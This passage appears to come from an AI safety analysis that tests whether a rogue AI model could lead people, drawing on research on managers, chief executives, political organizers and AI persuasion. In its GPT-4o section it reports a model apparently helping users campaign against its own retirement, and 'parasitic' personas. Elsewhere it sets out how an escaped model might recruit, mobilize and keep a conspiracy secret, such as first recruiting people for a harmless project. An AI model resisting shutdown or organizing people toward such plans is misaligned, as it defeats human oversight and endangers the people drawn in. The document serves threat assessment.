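A developer who wants to compare a model with "the median manager" or "the top 1%" has to turn these ranks into scores. If leader effects follow a bell curve, each rank corresponds to a fixed number of standard deviations, *z*, above or below the median:

*leader's score = z × standard deviation of the leader effect*

A median manager has a *z* of 0, and the top 1% starts at about 2.33. A manager's expected gain over the median is *z* times 4.74 transactions at the service company, or *z* times 0.22 in the laboratory.

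| Rank among managers | *z* | Service company: extra transactions per hour, team of nine | Laboratory: gain in team score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 84th percentile | 1.00 | 4.7 | 0.22 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 6.1 | 0.28 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 11.0 | 0.51 |

A boss at the 99th percentile adds just over 10% to the service team's output. In the laboratory, a manager of that rank would move an average team ahead of about 70% of teams. These gains are useful but smaller than one might expect from a top 1% manager. For routine work, a model as good as the median manager would get most of the output that an exceptional manager could get from the same group.

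The last row is the least reliable. Lazear and colleagues assumed the bell curve to make their estimates, and only about 19 of their bosses would be in the top 1%, while the laboratory would have had two. The worst potential bosses were also missing from the data, because the company would not have promoted them or would soon have lost them. Bosses in the bottom tenth were more than twice as likely as the rest to leave.

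A score of 0 is the effect of an average person who already has the job, with a team that someone else has recruited and paid. A model that scores 0 in the same job has therefore shown that it can use a manager's position about as well as a typical manager, but not that it could have got the position.

### Chief executives

A catastrophe that needs hundreds or thousands of people involves far more people than a supervisor's team of nine. Chief executives work on that larger scale, and economists have tried to measure their effects in much the same way. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked top managers who moved between firms. If a firm's borrowing rises when an executive arrives, and the same happens at the executive's next firm, the method attributes the change to the executive.

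Bertrand and Schoar found that individual managers explained a significant part of the differences in firms' investment, finances and organization. Managers with an MBA tended to follow more aggressive strategies, and those from older generations were more conservative. *Managing With Style* also links managers' styles to firm performance. Managers who had a better effect on performance earned more and were more likely to work at well-governed firms.

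This is good evidence that it matters who is in charge, but much of it concerns decisions, and a model could choose a sensible level of debt without being able to lead anyone. In an experiment at Cambridge Judge Business School, GPT-4o and 344 people (the number given in heise online's *AI as boss*) made the strategic decisions for a simulated car company. The model did better on profit and market share but coped badly with unexpected shocks. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model might handle the shocks. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about premise 5, because a simulated factory builds whatever the player orders, whereas real engineers can object or resign.

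Researchers also disagree about how much of a firm's success is due to its chief executive and how much to luck. Suppose 1,000 chief executives have no effect at all, and each has an even chance of beating the industry in any year. About 31 of them would beat it five years in a row, and the press would probably praise them. Chance also inflates statistical estimates, as it did with the six groups per leader in the hidden profile experiment. With five annual results per executive, chance alone would make chief executives appear to explain about 20% of the variation in firms' results, so an estimate of 20% would be no evidence that they matter. Researchers can subtract the share expected from chance, but they can reasonably disagree about how much to subtract because annual results are not independent of one another.

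Luck can also be mistaken for ability. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) found that individual managers help explain how exposed their firms are to movements in the whole market. An executive who increases that exposure will seem more able in a boom than in a slump, even if their ability hasn't changed. The state of the economy also affects who gets to the top and how they manage. *Shaped by Booms and Busts* (Schoar and Zuo, 2011) found that economic conditions when managers started work had lasting effects on their careers.

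Even a real effect on a firm need not reflect a large difference in skill. In the theory Dessein and Santos present in *Managerial Style and Attention*, managers have limited attention and tend to spend it where they are already expert. In a complex environment this magnifies small differences in expertise, so two executives of nearly equal ability could run the same firm in very different ways. If so, a model slightly better or worse than a chief executive at some part of the job might make the firm perform much better or worse, and the firm's results would be a poor measure of the difference in their ability.

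Laboratory experiments assign managers to teams at random, but boards choose chief executives for a reason. A firm in trouble may hire someone known for cutting costs, even though it would have cut costs under almost anyone. Tracking executives who move between firms also can't measure the effect of those who stay at one firm, because it can't separate their effect from the firm's.

Testers could try to avoid all this by giving chief executives the same laboratory tasks as everyone else, but very few people run large organizations, and their time is expensive. If testers recruited 24, the number of experts in *TasteVal*, the error in the median would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they could not locate the top 1%. The tasks also involve directing two workers for eight minutes, which is a supervisor's job. The results would therefore show how well chief executives supervise,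 which is probably not the ability testers wanted as the baseline.

### Passing for a chief executive in writing

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) used a real chief executive and real employees, but it measured something narrower than leadership. It adapted the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human. An AI trained on the chief executive's past messages imitates that executive, and the employees judge whether it passes.

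*How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking To …*, a blog summary of the study, describes a company with 800 employees and a bot whose training material included the chief executive's emails and Slack messages. The researchers took ten questions that new staff had asked at a recent session and got answers from both the chief executive and the bot. They then invited every employee to work out which was which. The 105 who took part correctly identified 61% of the chief executive's answers and 57% of the bot's, or 59% overall.

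Guessing would give 50%. We would expect a score of 59% from people who recognised the author 18% of the time and guessed the rest. About nine in ten of these employees had been at the company for at least three years, and they knew that some of the answers came from a bot. People reading an ordinary message, with no reason to be suspicious, would probably do worse.

Employees rated answers as less helpful when they believed the bot had written them, whether or not it had. Choudhury and colleagues ran a second study with a general audience, using public statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them. People again rated answers lower when they were labelled as AI, even if a chief executive had given them.

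Passing this test requires much less than leading does. Nobody had to do anything after reading the answers, and the bot never had to get two departments to cooperate, persuade an unhappy engineer to stay, or keep a promise it had made the month before. According to the blog summary, electronic communication takes up about a quarter of a typical chief executive's time, so even a perfect imitation would cover a limited part of the job. The questions also came from new staff at an existing company, where the chief executive already had authority.

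That authority is the more worrying part of the result for a safety case. If employees follow an instruction because they think it came from their chief executive, the model is relying on the executive's authority and needs very little leadership ability of its own. A low score on a test of leading strangers would be weak evidence that this plan would fail, so a developer would need other evidence, such as whether staff confirm unusual requests by phone.

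### Separating skill from position

Much of what managers and executives achieve depends on the positions they hold. According to Lazear and colleagues, a supervisor may have the power to hire, fire, assign work, instruct, motivate and reward. Only instructing and motivating depend mainly on the person. The other powers require a firm that pays wages and courts that enforce its contracts. A chief executive relies on even more support, including thousands of existing staff and layers of managers who pass instructions down.

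Studies that move people between jobs are designed to remove the effect of position. If every boss at the service company has the same powers, those powers cancel out when we compare one boss with another. This makes ordinary managers an attractive baseline. They are also numerous, testers can randomly assign them to teams, and a model can fill the same role. But this limits what we can learn from the comparison, because the powers that cancel out may be what made the group work at all. Chief executives' powers don't cancel out, because no two firms give their leaders the same staff, money or reputation.

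Whether a rogue model would have these resources depends on how it goes rogue. One that had escaped onto the internet would start with no payroll or staff. It could earn or steal money, but it could not sign an employment contract in its own name. It might find a person willing to register a company and sign for it, which would solve much of the legal problem but leave the model dependent on someone who could change their mind. An ordinary manager's score with a paid team is the wrong comparison for this kind of model.

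A model that misbehaves while doing a job its owner gave it is in a much stronger position than one that must build an organization from nothing, and companies are already giving AI parts of managers' jobs. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes companies increasingly using AI to monitor and evaluate work. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports an experiment with managers, some of whose organizations already had "AI employees". *AI CEO Clones Are Here* (House, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Customers Bank had an AI version of himself deliver prepared remarks on an earnings call, and that Meta is developing an AI Mark Zuckerberg to communicate with its staff. A model in such a role, or one that an owner has put in charge of a shop, can fairly be compared with ordinary managers because it would have much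 of what they have.

A developer could measure skill and position separately by having people and models each lead some groups with a manager's powers and some without. Suppose median managers' groups score 70 out of 100 when the leader has a budget and can dismiss people, and 40 when the leader has neither. The model's groups score 55 and 38. The model looks clearly worse than the managers when leaders have these powers but is almost as good when they don't, because most of the managers' advantage came from knowing how to use a budget. A developer who ran only the first comparison would overestimate the margin of safety if the model escaped.

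The followers in such a test should be people. In the experiment by Agachan and colleagues, the manager's authority over its AI workers consisted of instructions in a prompt, and a worker that ignored the instructions would have faced no penalty. AI followers may therefore obey a leader whom people would obey only if they were paid or trusted the leader.

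## Organizers of political movements as the baseline

Like a model that has escaped onto the internet, organizers of political movements start with no payroll, contracts or job title. Employers, police or rival groups often want them to fail, and they ask followers to risk time, money or safety for a result that may never come. This makes organizers a closer match than managers for the threat that premise 5 addresses, the claim that a model could not get people to do the work for it.

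*Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) studies "line leaders" in Myanmar's garment unions, who recruit members on the factory floor, coordinate them and keep them motivated. Line leaders are not paid for this work and earn less than other workers, and 41% reported that their union activity had put them at a disadvantage in the factory. The national confederation wanted one line leader for every ten workers but had one for every 60. Boudreau and colleagues define leadership as getting others to follow without the power to compel them or a contract to reward them, which is roughly the ability a manager would have left without the position.

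### Evidence that organizers make a difference

The person speaking at the front of a crowd may only be the most visible member of a group that would have marched anyway. To tell whether a leader brought the crowd there, researchers need leaders who came to a place for reasons unrelated to what its people already wanted.

*Leadership and Social Movements* (Dippel and Heblich, 2018) studies a group that comes close. After the German revolutions of 1848–49 failed, the authorities drove out many of the leaders, and several hundred settled in the United States. These "Forty-Eighters" later campaigned against slavery, and when the Civil War began in 1861 they urged men to volunteer for the Union Army. Dippel and Heblich traced almost 500 of them and used the army's rosters to work out how many men each town had sent. They compared 54 towns where at least one Forty-Eighter lived with 207 similar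 towns that had none.

The Forty-Eighter towns had about two thirds more enlistments, or about eight extra recruits per 100 adult men at the median enlistment rate of 12 per 100. The paper's regression coefficients, about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, would imply an increase nearer 80%, so two thirds may be low. Some towns had several Forty-Eighters, so we can't treat the figure as the effect of one person.

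The exiles might also have chosen towns where feeling against slavery was already rising. Dippel and Heblich tested this using the ships that brought the exiles over. Most Forty-Eighters had left in a hurry with no destination in mind, and they spent six to ten weeks at sea with strangers who often did have a destination. The researchers found 152 Forty-Eighters on 136 ships, and 46% of these settled in a town that a fellow passenger had named as a destination. When Dippel and Heblich used only the variation in settlement that came from these chance acquaintances, the effect on enlistment was about the same. Other Germans who arrived in the same years had no such effect.

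Desertion reveals more about leadership ability than enlistment does, because enlisting takes a day but a soldier then has to stay for years. Soldiers whose captain was a Forty-Eighter were 25% less likely to desert, after adjustments for rank, ancestry, year of enlistment and the mix of ancestries in the company. About 8% of all soldiers deserted, so a company of 100 would have had roughly two fewer deserters. This result is based on only 22 captains, and men who chose to serve under a known revolutionary may have been more committed from the start.

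Before negotiations over Myanmar's national minimum wage in 2020, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned union line leaders, unannounced, to some of the groups where workers discussed what wage to ask for. The leaders raised consensus around the union's preferred wage by 22%. They rarely mentioned their union role, and leaders from other factories did about as well as the workers' own leaders.

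A second experiment tested whether leaders could get workers to act, not just agree on a wage. Workers were asked to give up the rest of their one free day to answer a survey for the union's wage campaign. The union's training centre would receive an extra donation for each discussion group that attended in full, so each person's attendance was worth more if the others came. An invitation from a leader did not by itself affect attendance. But attendance was 36% higher when workers heard that a leader would invite all but one of the group than when they heard that the leader would invite only one.

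The second result is tentative because the pandemic cut the sample short. It suggests that organizers are valuable partly because they convince people that others will come, and a model can send that message as easily as a person can. The message could also backfire, because in a protest experiment in Hong Kong, people were less likely to turn out when they expected others to.

### Who went to Mississippi

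The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights group, asked its volunteers for much more than a free afternoon in 1964. In its "Freedom Summer" campaign, more than 1,000 people, mostly white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register voters and run improvised schools. Local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Freedom Summer*, the sociologist Doug McAdam's book on the campaign. Dozens more endured beatings and arrests.

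McAdam found the volunteers' application files at the Martin Luther King Center in Atlanta, according to the French journal Contretemps. He compared 720 people who went with 241 who had applied but did not go. The follow-through rate among these applicants, meaning the share of those who agreed to act and then did, was about 75%. Everyone in both groups had cared enough to apply, so the comparison helps separate belief from the factors that turn it into action. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants.

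This is a correlation. Committed people tend to make committed friends, so some of the ties may have been a sign of commitment rather than a cause of it. Still, the result suggests that a model recruiting isolated strangers over the internet would lose many of them once they faced real danger.

But the ties McAdam counted were between participants, and an organizer can use friendships without being part of them. The Turner societies, German-American gymnastics clubs in which many Forty-Eighters were active, often joined the Union Army as a group. A model could likewise try to recruit a whole club or congregation, although it would first have to win over someone the members trust. The volunteers' earlier civil rights work suggests that an organizer could also start with safe requests and gradually make harder ones, though this would be slow.

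### Turning supporters into leaders

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes two ways of getting people involved in a cause. One is to get as many people as possible to do something easy, such as signing a petition. The other is to give supporters responsibility and train them to lead others. Han found that the most active local groups did both.

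Myanmar's unions depend on the second approach. Members recommend about two thirds of the line leaders from among themselves, and many line leaders later become union officers. This lets a movement grow beyond the number of people its founder can deal with personally. It would especially help a model, because the new leaders could do the work that requires meeting people face to face.

A test that only counts recruits would miss this ability. Testers could instead let a model organize a harmless volunteer project for two months, switch the model off for two weeks, and see how much work continues. If the work stops at once, the model has recruited helpers but nobody who can lead the project without it. If the work continues, switching off the model may not stop a harmful project either.

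### Failures, circumstances and rare success

The organizers we know about are mostly those who succeeded, so a baseline built from famous leaders would be far too high. The average of everyone who ever tried to start a movement would be too low, because most of them may have achieved so little that an AI that matched them would be harmless.

Dippel and Heblich avoid part of this problem by choosing leaders for their role in a revolution that had already failed. They then count the towns where those leaders lived, whether or not the leaders did anything notable there. But their sample still leaves out the many revolutionaries whom historians never recorded.

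The Forty-Eighters also show how much circumstances matter. They lost in Germany in 1849 and were politically quiet in their first years in America. In 1854 the Kansas–Nebraska Act reopened the national conflict over slavery, and within a few years they were influential. Their ability can hardly have changed that much, so in the formula for group performance, *L*, the leader effect, probably stayed about the same while *D*, the difficulty of the task, fell sharply. In a passage reproduced in *McAdam on Freedom Summer volunteers*, McAdam allows for both influences, describing people as the pilots of history as well as its passengers. A person may get one such opportunity in a lifetime, whereas a model with many copies could try in a hundred places and focus on the few where conditions were good.

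Success is also too rare to use as a test score. Suppose an average organizer builds a lasting movement in 1% of attempts and an excellent one in 2%. Testers would need about 2,300 attempts by each to tell them apart reliably. Testers could instead measure the share of invited people who turn up. If the two organizers got 40% and 50%, about 390 invitations each would be enough, provided that people decided independently.

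Experts may disagree about whether a movement succeeded, even in hindsight. The historian David Garrow considers Freedom Summer a strategic blunder, while McAdam sees it as a high point for the American New Left. Attendance, follow-through and retention are less open to dispute.

### Local organizers, national leaders and founders of small groups

"Political organizer" could refer to at least three kinds of people, and a model might be as good as one kind but much worse than the others.

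Local volunteer organizers are the easiest to measure because there are many of them, testers could draw them at random from a union or charity, and they could all do the same task. Boudreau and colleagues used line leaders in their experiments because their sample included 170 of them but only 18 union presidents. A local organizer may directly lead only a few dozen people, but the Forty-Eighters' effect on enlistment came from leadership at this level, in towns small enough to have closely similar towns for comparison. A model that equalled a good local organizer and ran in many places at once might therefore have a large effect even without exceptional oratory.

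A national movement leader is a poor baseline for the same reasons as a chief executive, and a model could probably carry out most dangerous plans without matching such a leader. If a developer argues only that its model can't lead a movement as well as Gandhi did, its safety case omits most of the ways the model could be dangerous.

The founder of a small, closely bound group needs a different ability, since such a founder may attract very few people but get extraordinary commitment from them. For a secret plan, this matters more than drawing a crowd. Suppose 20 people must keep a secret for a year. If each has a 1% chance of giving it away in any month, the secret has only about a 9% chance of lasting. If loyalty to the group cuts each person's monthly risk to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 79%. Each added recruit makes the secret harder to keep, so a founder who selects ten people carefully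 could be more dangerous than an organizer who attracts tens of thousands.

Survivorship bias is probably worst for founders, because groups that broke up after three meetings leave almost no record, while notorious ones are well documented. Testers also can't ask volunteers to do anything dangerous, but they could measure something milder, such as how many members of a hobby group keep a harmless secret when a stranger offers them money for it. A low score would be only weak evidence of inability, since people may guard a harmless secret much less carefully than one that protects a cause they believe in.

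### A body, a shared past and something to lose

A defender of premise 5 could reply that people follow organizers for reasons that a model can't supply. An organizer can stand beside followers, may have grown up among them, and can lose a job or a life for the cause. A model that urges people into danger runs safely on a server, so it isn't there with them, didn't grow up among them, and doesn't face the same risks.

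The historical evidence gives this reply some support. In the week a Forty-Eighter enlisted, enlistments in the town rose by about 70%, and the following week they were still about 40% higher. Soldiers were also 11% less likely to desert if a Forty-Eighter served in their company as a private or junior officer. Dippel and Heblich treat the rise in enlistments as only suggestive, since a Forty-Eighter may have enlisted when the whole town was already excited. But it makes sense that people trust a leader who takes the same risks they do. In Myanmar, the line leaders' lower pay and trouble at work may similarly reassure members that their leaders are sincere.

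A shared past seems less essential. Leaders in Myanmar influenced workers they had never worked with about as much as those they had, although the leaders were garment workers too and knew the same problems. According to UCLA Anderson Review, an early version of the research on the Forty-Eighters left unresolved whether they influenced only fellow German Americans. If so, a common language and history may explain much of their influence.

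Having a body also matters less for some organizing methods than for others. The Forty-Eighters' newspapers reached people who had never met them. Dippel and Heblich roughly calculate that newspapers and Turner societies together account for about a quarter of the Forty-Eighters' effect on enlistment. A model could write for a newspaper today and leave the speeches to a human ally who has a body, a local history and something to lose.

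### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

People have already organized on behalf of an AI model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal (Willison, 2025). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead with the removal.

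Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, about 11% were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions, and only 2% were about finding an alternative. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement also accused OpenAI of breaking its promises.

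There is about one such account for every 30,000 ChatGPT users, based on a 2025 figure of 190 million daily users. A model with that many users could gather thousands of supporters even if it had almost no effect on most of its users.

Results varied widely even for the same demand. The largest petition on the Change.org page *4o* shows 23,689 supporters. Two others, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* and *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, had 1,196 and 513 signatures. The largest alone would give an inflated idea of what such a campaign usually achieves.

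GPT-4o's part in causing any of this is much less clear. The most direct evidence is an August 2025 post by an OpenAI employee known as "roon", who wrote that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) preserves the post and a reply from another user, who thought the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written the messages. Roon was guessing from the style, which heavy users may have picked up. Roon was also not neutral, and by November was publicly hoping that the model would die soon. Even if roon was right, the users may have decided to complain before they asked GPT-4o to draft their messages.

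Customers can also revolt without anyone leading them. In 1985, Coca-Cola received so many complaints about its new recipe that it brought back the old one within three months. Many GPT-4o users similarly objected to losing a product they paid for. Wu found that 29% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights, and 28% to the lack of an equivalent replacement.

Unlike a soft drink, GPT-4o had talked to its supporters for months. The most common reason in Wu's data, at 37%, was trust or a continuing relationship with the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27%, twice the share that showed practical dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

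This weakens the claim that a model must lack a shared past or a personal stake. Long conversations felt to users like a shared past, and those who saw GPT-4o's retirement as a death believed that its life was at stake. Whether followers believe a leader has these things may matter more for leadership than whether the leader actually has them.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay from September 2025, describes cases in which the model seems to have played a larger part. It draws on a search of Reddit for users who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many then posted the persona's manifestos, founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights or shared prompts for producing similar personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project of this kind. The essay also suggests that GPT-4o's return in August may not have been simply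 luck for the model, but an ordinary customer revolt could have had the same result.

These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often a conversation with GPT-4o ends this way. One commenter objected that "parasitic" is the wrong word, because users who think a chatbot is a person in trouble are only trying to help it. That may be a fairer description of the users, but the cases still count against premise 5. Organizers have always relied on altruism, and a model that can inspire it has gained followers without paying them. The objection does suggest that the users' beliefs about AI explain much of what happened, and that the model needed less skill than the results imply.

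Recruiting sympathizers is also only part of leadership ability. For the other parts, the visible evidence points mostly to human organizers using AI as a tool. *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), a Chinese version of the #keep4o movement's press release, credits Claude with the translation. Claude is made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and had no obvious stake in the outcome.

The campaigns are also weak evidence that people would take serious risks for a model, because posting a hashtag or signing a petition takes minutes and carries little danger compared with going to Mississippi. Wider support did not guarantee success either. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, when OpenAI refused to give way.

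OpenAI could learn more about GPT-4o's contribution from its chat records than outsiders can from public posts. Those records should show whether the user or the model first suggested contacting the company, and whether the model followed up. GPT-4o was mostly a writing aid and an object of affection if users nearly always raised the idea themselves, but it was doing some of an organizer's work if it often raised the idea, kept encouraging people and told them what others were doing.

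## Span of control and influence over many people one at a time

GPT-4o reached its supporters through private one-on-one conversations and could hold huge numbers of these conversations at once, which no human organizer can do. A human leader's span of control, the number of people the leader directs without an intermediary, is often ten or fewer, so anyone who wants to lead hundreds of people has to work through others.

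### Why human leaders need intermediaries

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain why spans are small by counting the relationships a manager has to think about. A manager with *n* subordinates has *n* relationships with individuals. The subordinates also deal with each other, which adds *n*(*n* − 1) relationships if A's dealings with B count separately from B's dealings with A. And the manager may deal with any one subordinate while any combination of the others is present, which adds *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1). The total is:

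*relationships = n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)*

Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, and ten give 10 + 90 + 5,110 = 5,210.

The arithmetic is right, but it probably doesn't measure a manager's work. Most of the combinations never meet, and a meeting with three subordinates counts three times, once for each person the manager might be addressing. In the service company that Lazear and colleagues studied, supervisors had nine workers on average, or 2,376 relationships by this formula. They coped because each worker served customers separately. Counting each pair of people once gives 55 relationships for a manager with ten subordinates. That number still grows faster than the team, so the basic worry is reasonable for work like repairing the village hall, where everyone's job depends on someone else's.

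Leaders overcome the limit by adding layers. If a leader directs seven people, each of them directs seven more, and each of those directs another seven, the leader reaches 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 people. A fourth layer would bring the total to 2,800.

Each layer also loses part of the instruction. If each handover preserves 90% of it, only 73% survives three handovers. The leader depends on 56 intermediaries, who must be competent and willing, and any of them could go to the police. If one of the top seven quits, the leader loses touch with 57 people.

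Business managers once commonly had four or fewer direct reports, but the average moved towards ten in the 1980s as companies removed layers of management and information technology took over some of middle managers' work. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive roughly doubled at large US firms after the mid-1980s. These figures show what companies chose, which may be well below what their managers could have handled.

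The economist Luis Garicano argues that hierarchies exist because experts' time is scarce. According to *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), teaching every worker to solve every problem would cost too much, so most learn to solve routine problems and pass the hard ones up to someone who knows more.

In a simple version with two layers, each worker meets one problem an hour and solves a share *q* of them alone. The manager needs *h* hours for each of the others. The manager's time runs out when:

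*span = 1 / (h × (1 − q))*

If workers solve 80% of their problems themselves and the manager spends half an hour on each of the rest, the manager can direct ten people. Halving the time per problem doubles the span to 20, and so does training the workers to solve 90%. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite evidence from US law firms that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams.

An AI with a thousand copies has a thousand times as many hours for answering questions, so the limit on its span of control almost disappears. But in an inability argument the AI lacks the technical knowledge that the plan requires, and more copies don't supply it. The AI would have to pass the hard questions to human experts, whose time is still scarce. Garicano's theory also assumes that workers want to finish the job, which a leader of volunteers can't assume.

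### Many conversations at once

Copies of one model can pursue a single goal through many separate conversations at once (parallel one-to-one influence). Computing power and access to people, rather than attention, limit the number of conversations. Each follower hears from the leader directly, so the leader doesn't have to win over lieutenants or rely on them to pass on instructions accurately. Each copy can also tailor its messages to the person reading them.

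At 14 minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take one person about 23,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work, while copies of a model could finish them in a day.

Companies have already given their models this kind of reach. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A Gallup study reported in November 2026 surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. These people start the conversations themselves, and many presumably trust the answers.

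A model that has escaped onto the internet has no existing users. It would have to find people and get past spam filters and identity checks, and most strangers would ignore it. A model misbehaving inside a popular product already has users, but its developer may be able to read the conversations and can switch it off. Premise 5, the claim that a model could not get people to do the work for it, therefore needs a separate estimate in each case of how many people the model could reach.

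### Changing opinions by conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested which of these advantages matter for changing opinions. They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Fitting the argument to the person mattered much less. Giving the models information about a participant's views and background, or training them to use it, added an average of only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. But this information was fairly limited, and a model that had talked to someone for months would know much more. Even a model that starts with no information can adapt to a person's replies.

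The experiments also suggest that a small model can be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, generate at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

In later experiments, some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people, including competitive debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants rated how far they agreed with a UK policy before and after a text conversation, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

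| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but chance could explain the improvement.

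Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally associated with persuasion.

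Supplying many facts helps a model change people's minds, but it seems less useful for leading them. For example, a volunteer who has stopped coming to repair a flood-damaged hall probably doesn't need a long list of facts about flood damage.

The effects had also faded five to ten months later. The AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. A model could keep talking to its followers at little cost, but these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The participants were also paid to take part and were talking to strangers, and a friend's advice might easily outweigh the AI's.

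### From opinions to actions

Mobilization requires people to act, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with an unrelated conversation.

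The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed, but other results also suggest a weak relationship. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The most successful strategy for getting signatures let the model combine several methods, including helping people plan when and how to act.

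Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A model used to get people to act may therefore do better by searching for sympathizers than by arguing with opponents, and being able to reach many people makes that search easier. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle is getting people into a conversation at all, and participants in their study were paid to have one.

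AI also persuaded people to act when acting cost them money. In the last experiment with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants a new £1 bonus some months later, neither effect was detectable.

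These results make it hard to defend premise 5 by saying that people won't act on a machine's request. But the requests were small, and the donors were giving away money they had only just received, so the experiments don't show how many people would give up a Saturday or break the law.

### A simple model of mobilization

The number of people a model could mobilize depends on three things:

*people mobilized = conversations × share who agree × follow-through rate*

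Suppose copies of a model hold 100,000 conversations and 0.5% of the people, or 500, agree to help. If 21% of those 500 follow through, about 105 people act. The 21% rate comes from AI agents' attempts to recruit volunteers. Even with a very low agreement rate, the model gets help from about as many people as a small company employs.

The follow-through rate varies widely between settings. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) surveyed students at a Hong Kong university before and after the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. About 17% planned to go and 3% went, so there were fewer than one fifth as many marchers as planners. About three quarters of the Freedom Summer applicants took part. If 500 people agreed to participate, about 90 would do so at the Hong Kong rate and about 375 at the Freedom Summer rate.

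Because the terms multiply, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If the true agreement and follow-through rates are both half of what a developer measured, the model mobilizes 26 people, and if both are double, it mobilizes 420. A test that measures only one of these rates is therefore of little use.

The formula also takes the number of conversations as given, but a model without an audience has to get people to talk to it. If 2% of strangers reply to a message, the model must send five million messages to get 100,000 conversations. The rates are also unlikely to stay constant as the number of conversations grows. A sensible recruiter approaches the people most likely to agree first, so later conversations should yield less, although the model might learn from its early failures.

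### The cost of secrecy

Every approach also creates someone who might report it. If each person has a probability *r* of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that *N* approaches all stay secret is:

*chance of secrecy = (1 − r)^N*

If each person approached has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, 1,000 approaches stay secret about 37% of the time, and 100,000 almost never do. At the rates in the example, recruiting even ten people would take about 9,500 conversations, and the chance that nobody reported any of them would be about 1 in 14,000. The ability to talk to many people is therefore much more useful for an open campaign than for a conspiracy.

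A careful model could reduce this risk by recruiting its 105 people for a harmless project and only then telling them about the real plan. If each person had a 0.1% chance of reporting it, all 105 would keep quiet about 90% of the time. But people are surely more likely to report a dangerous request than an odd message from a stranger. If each person's chance of reporting were 2%, the chance that all 105 would keep quiet would fall to 12%.

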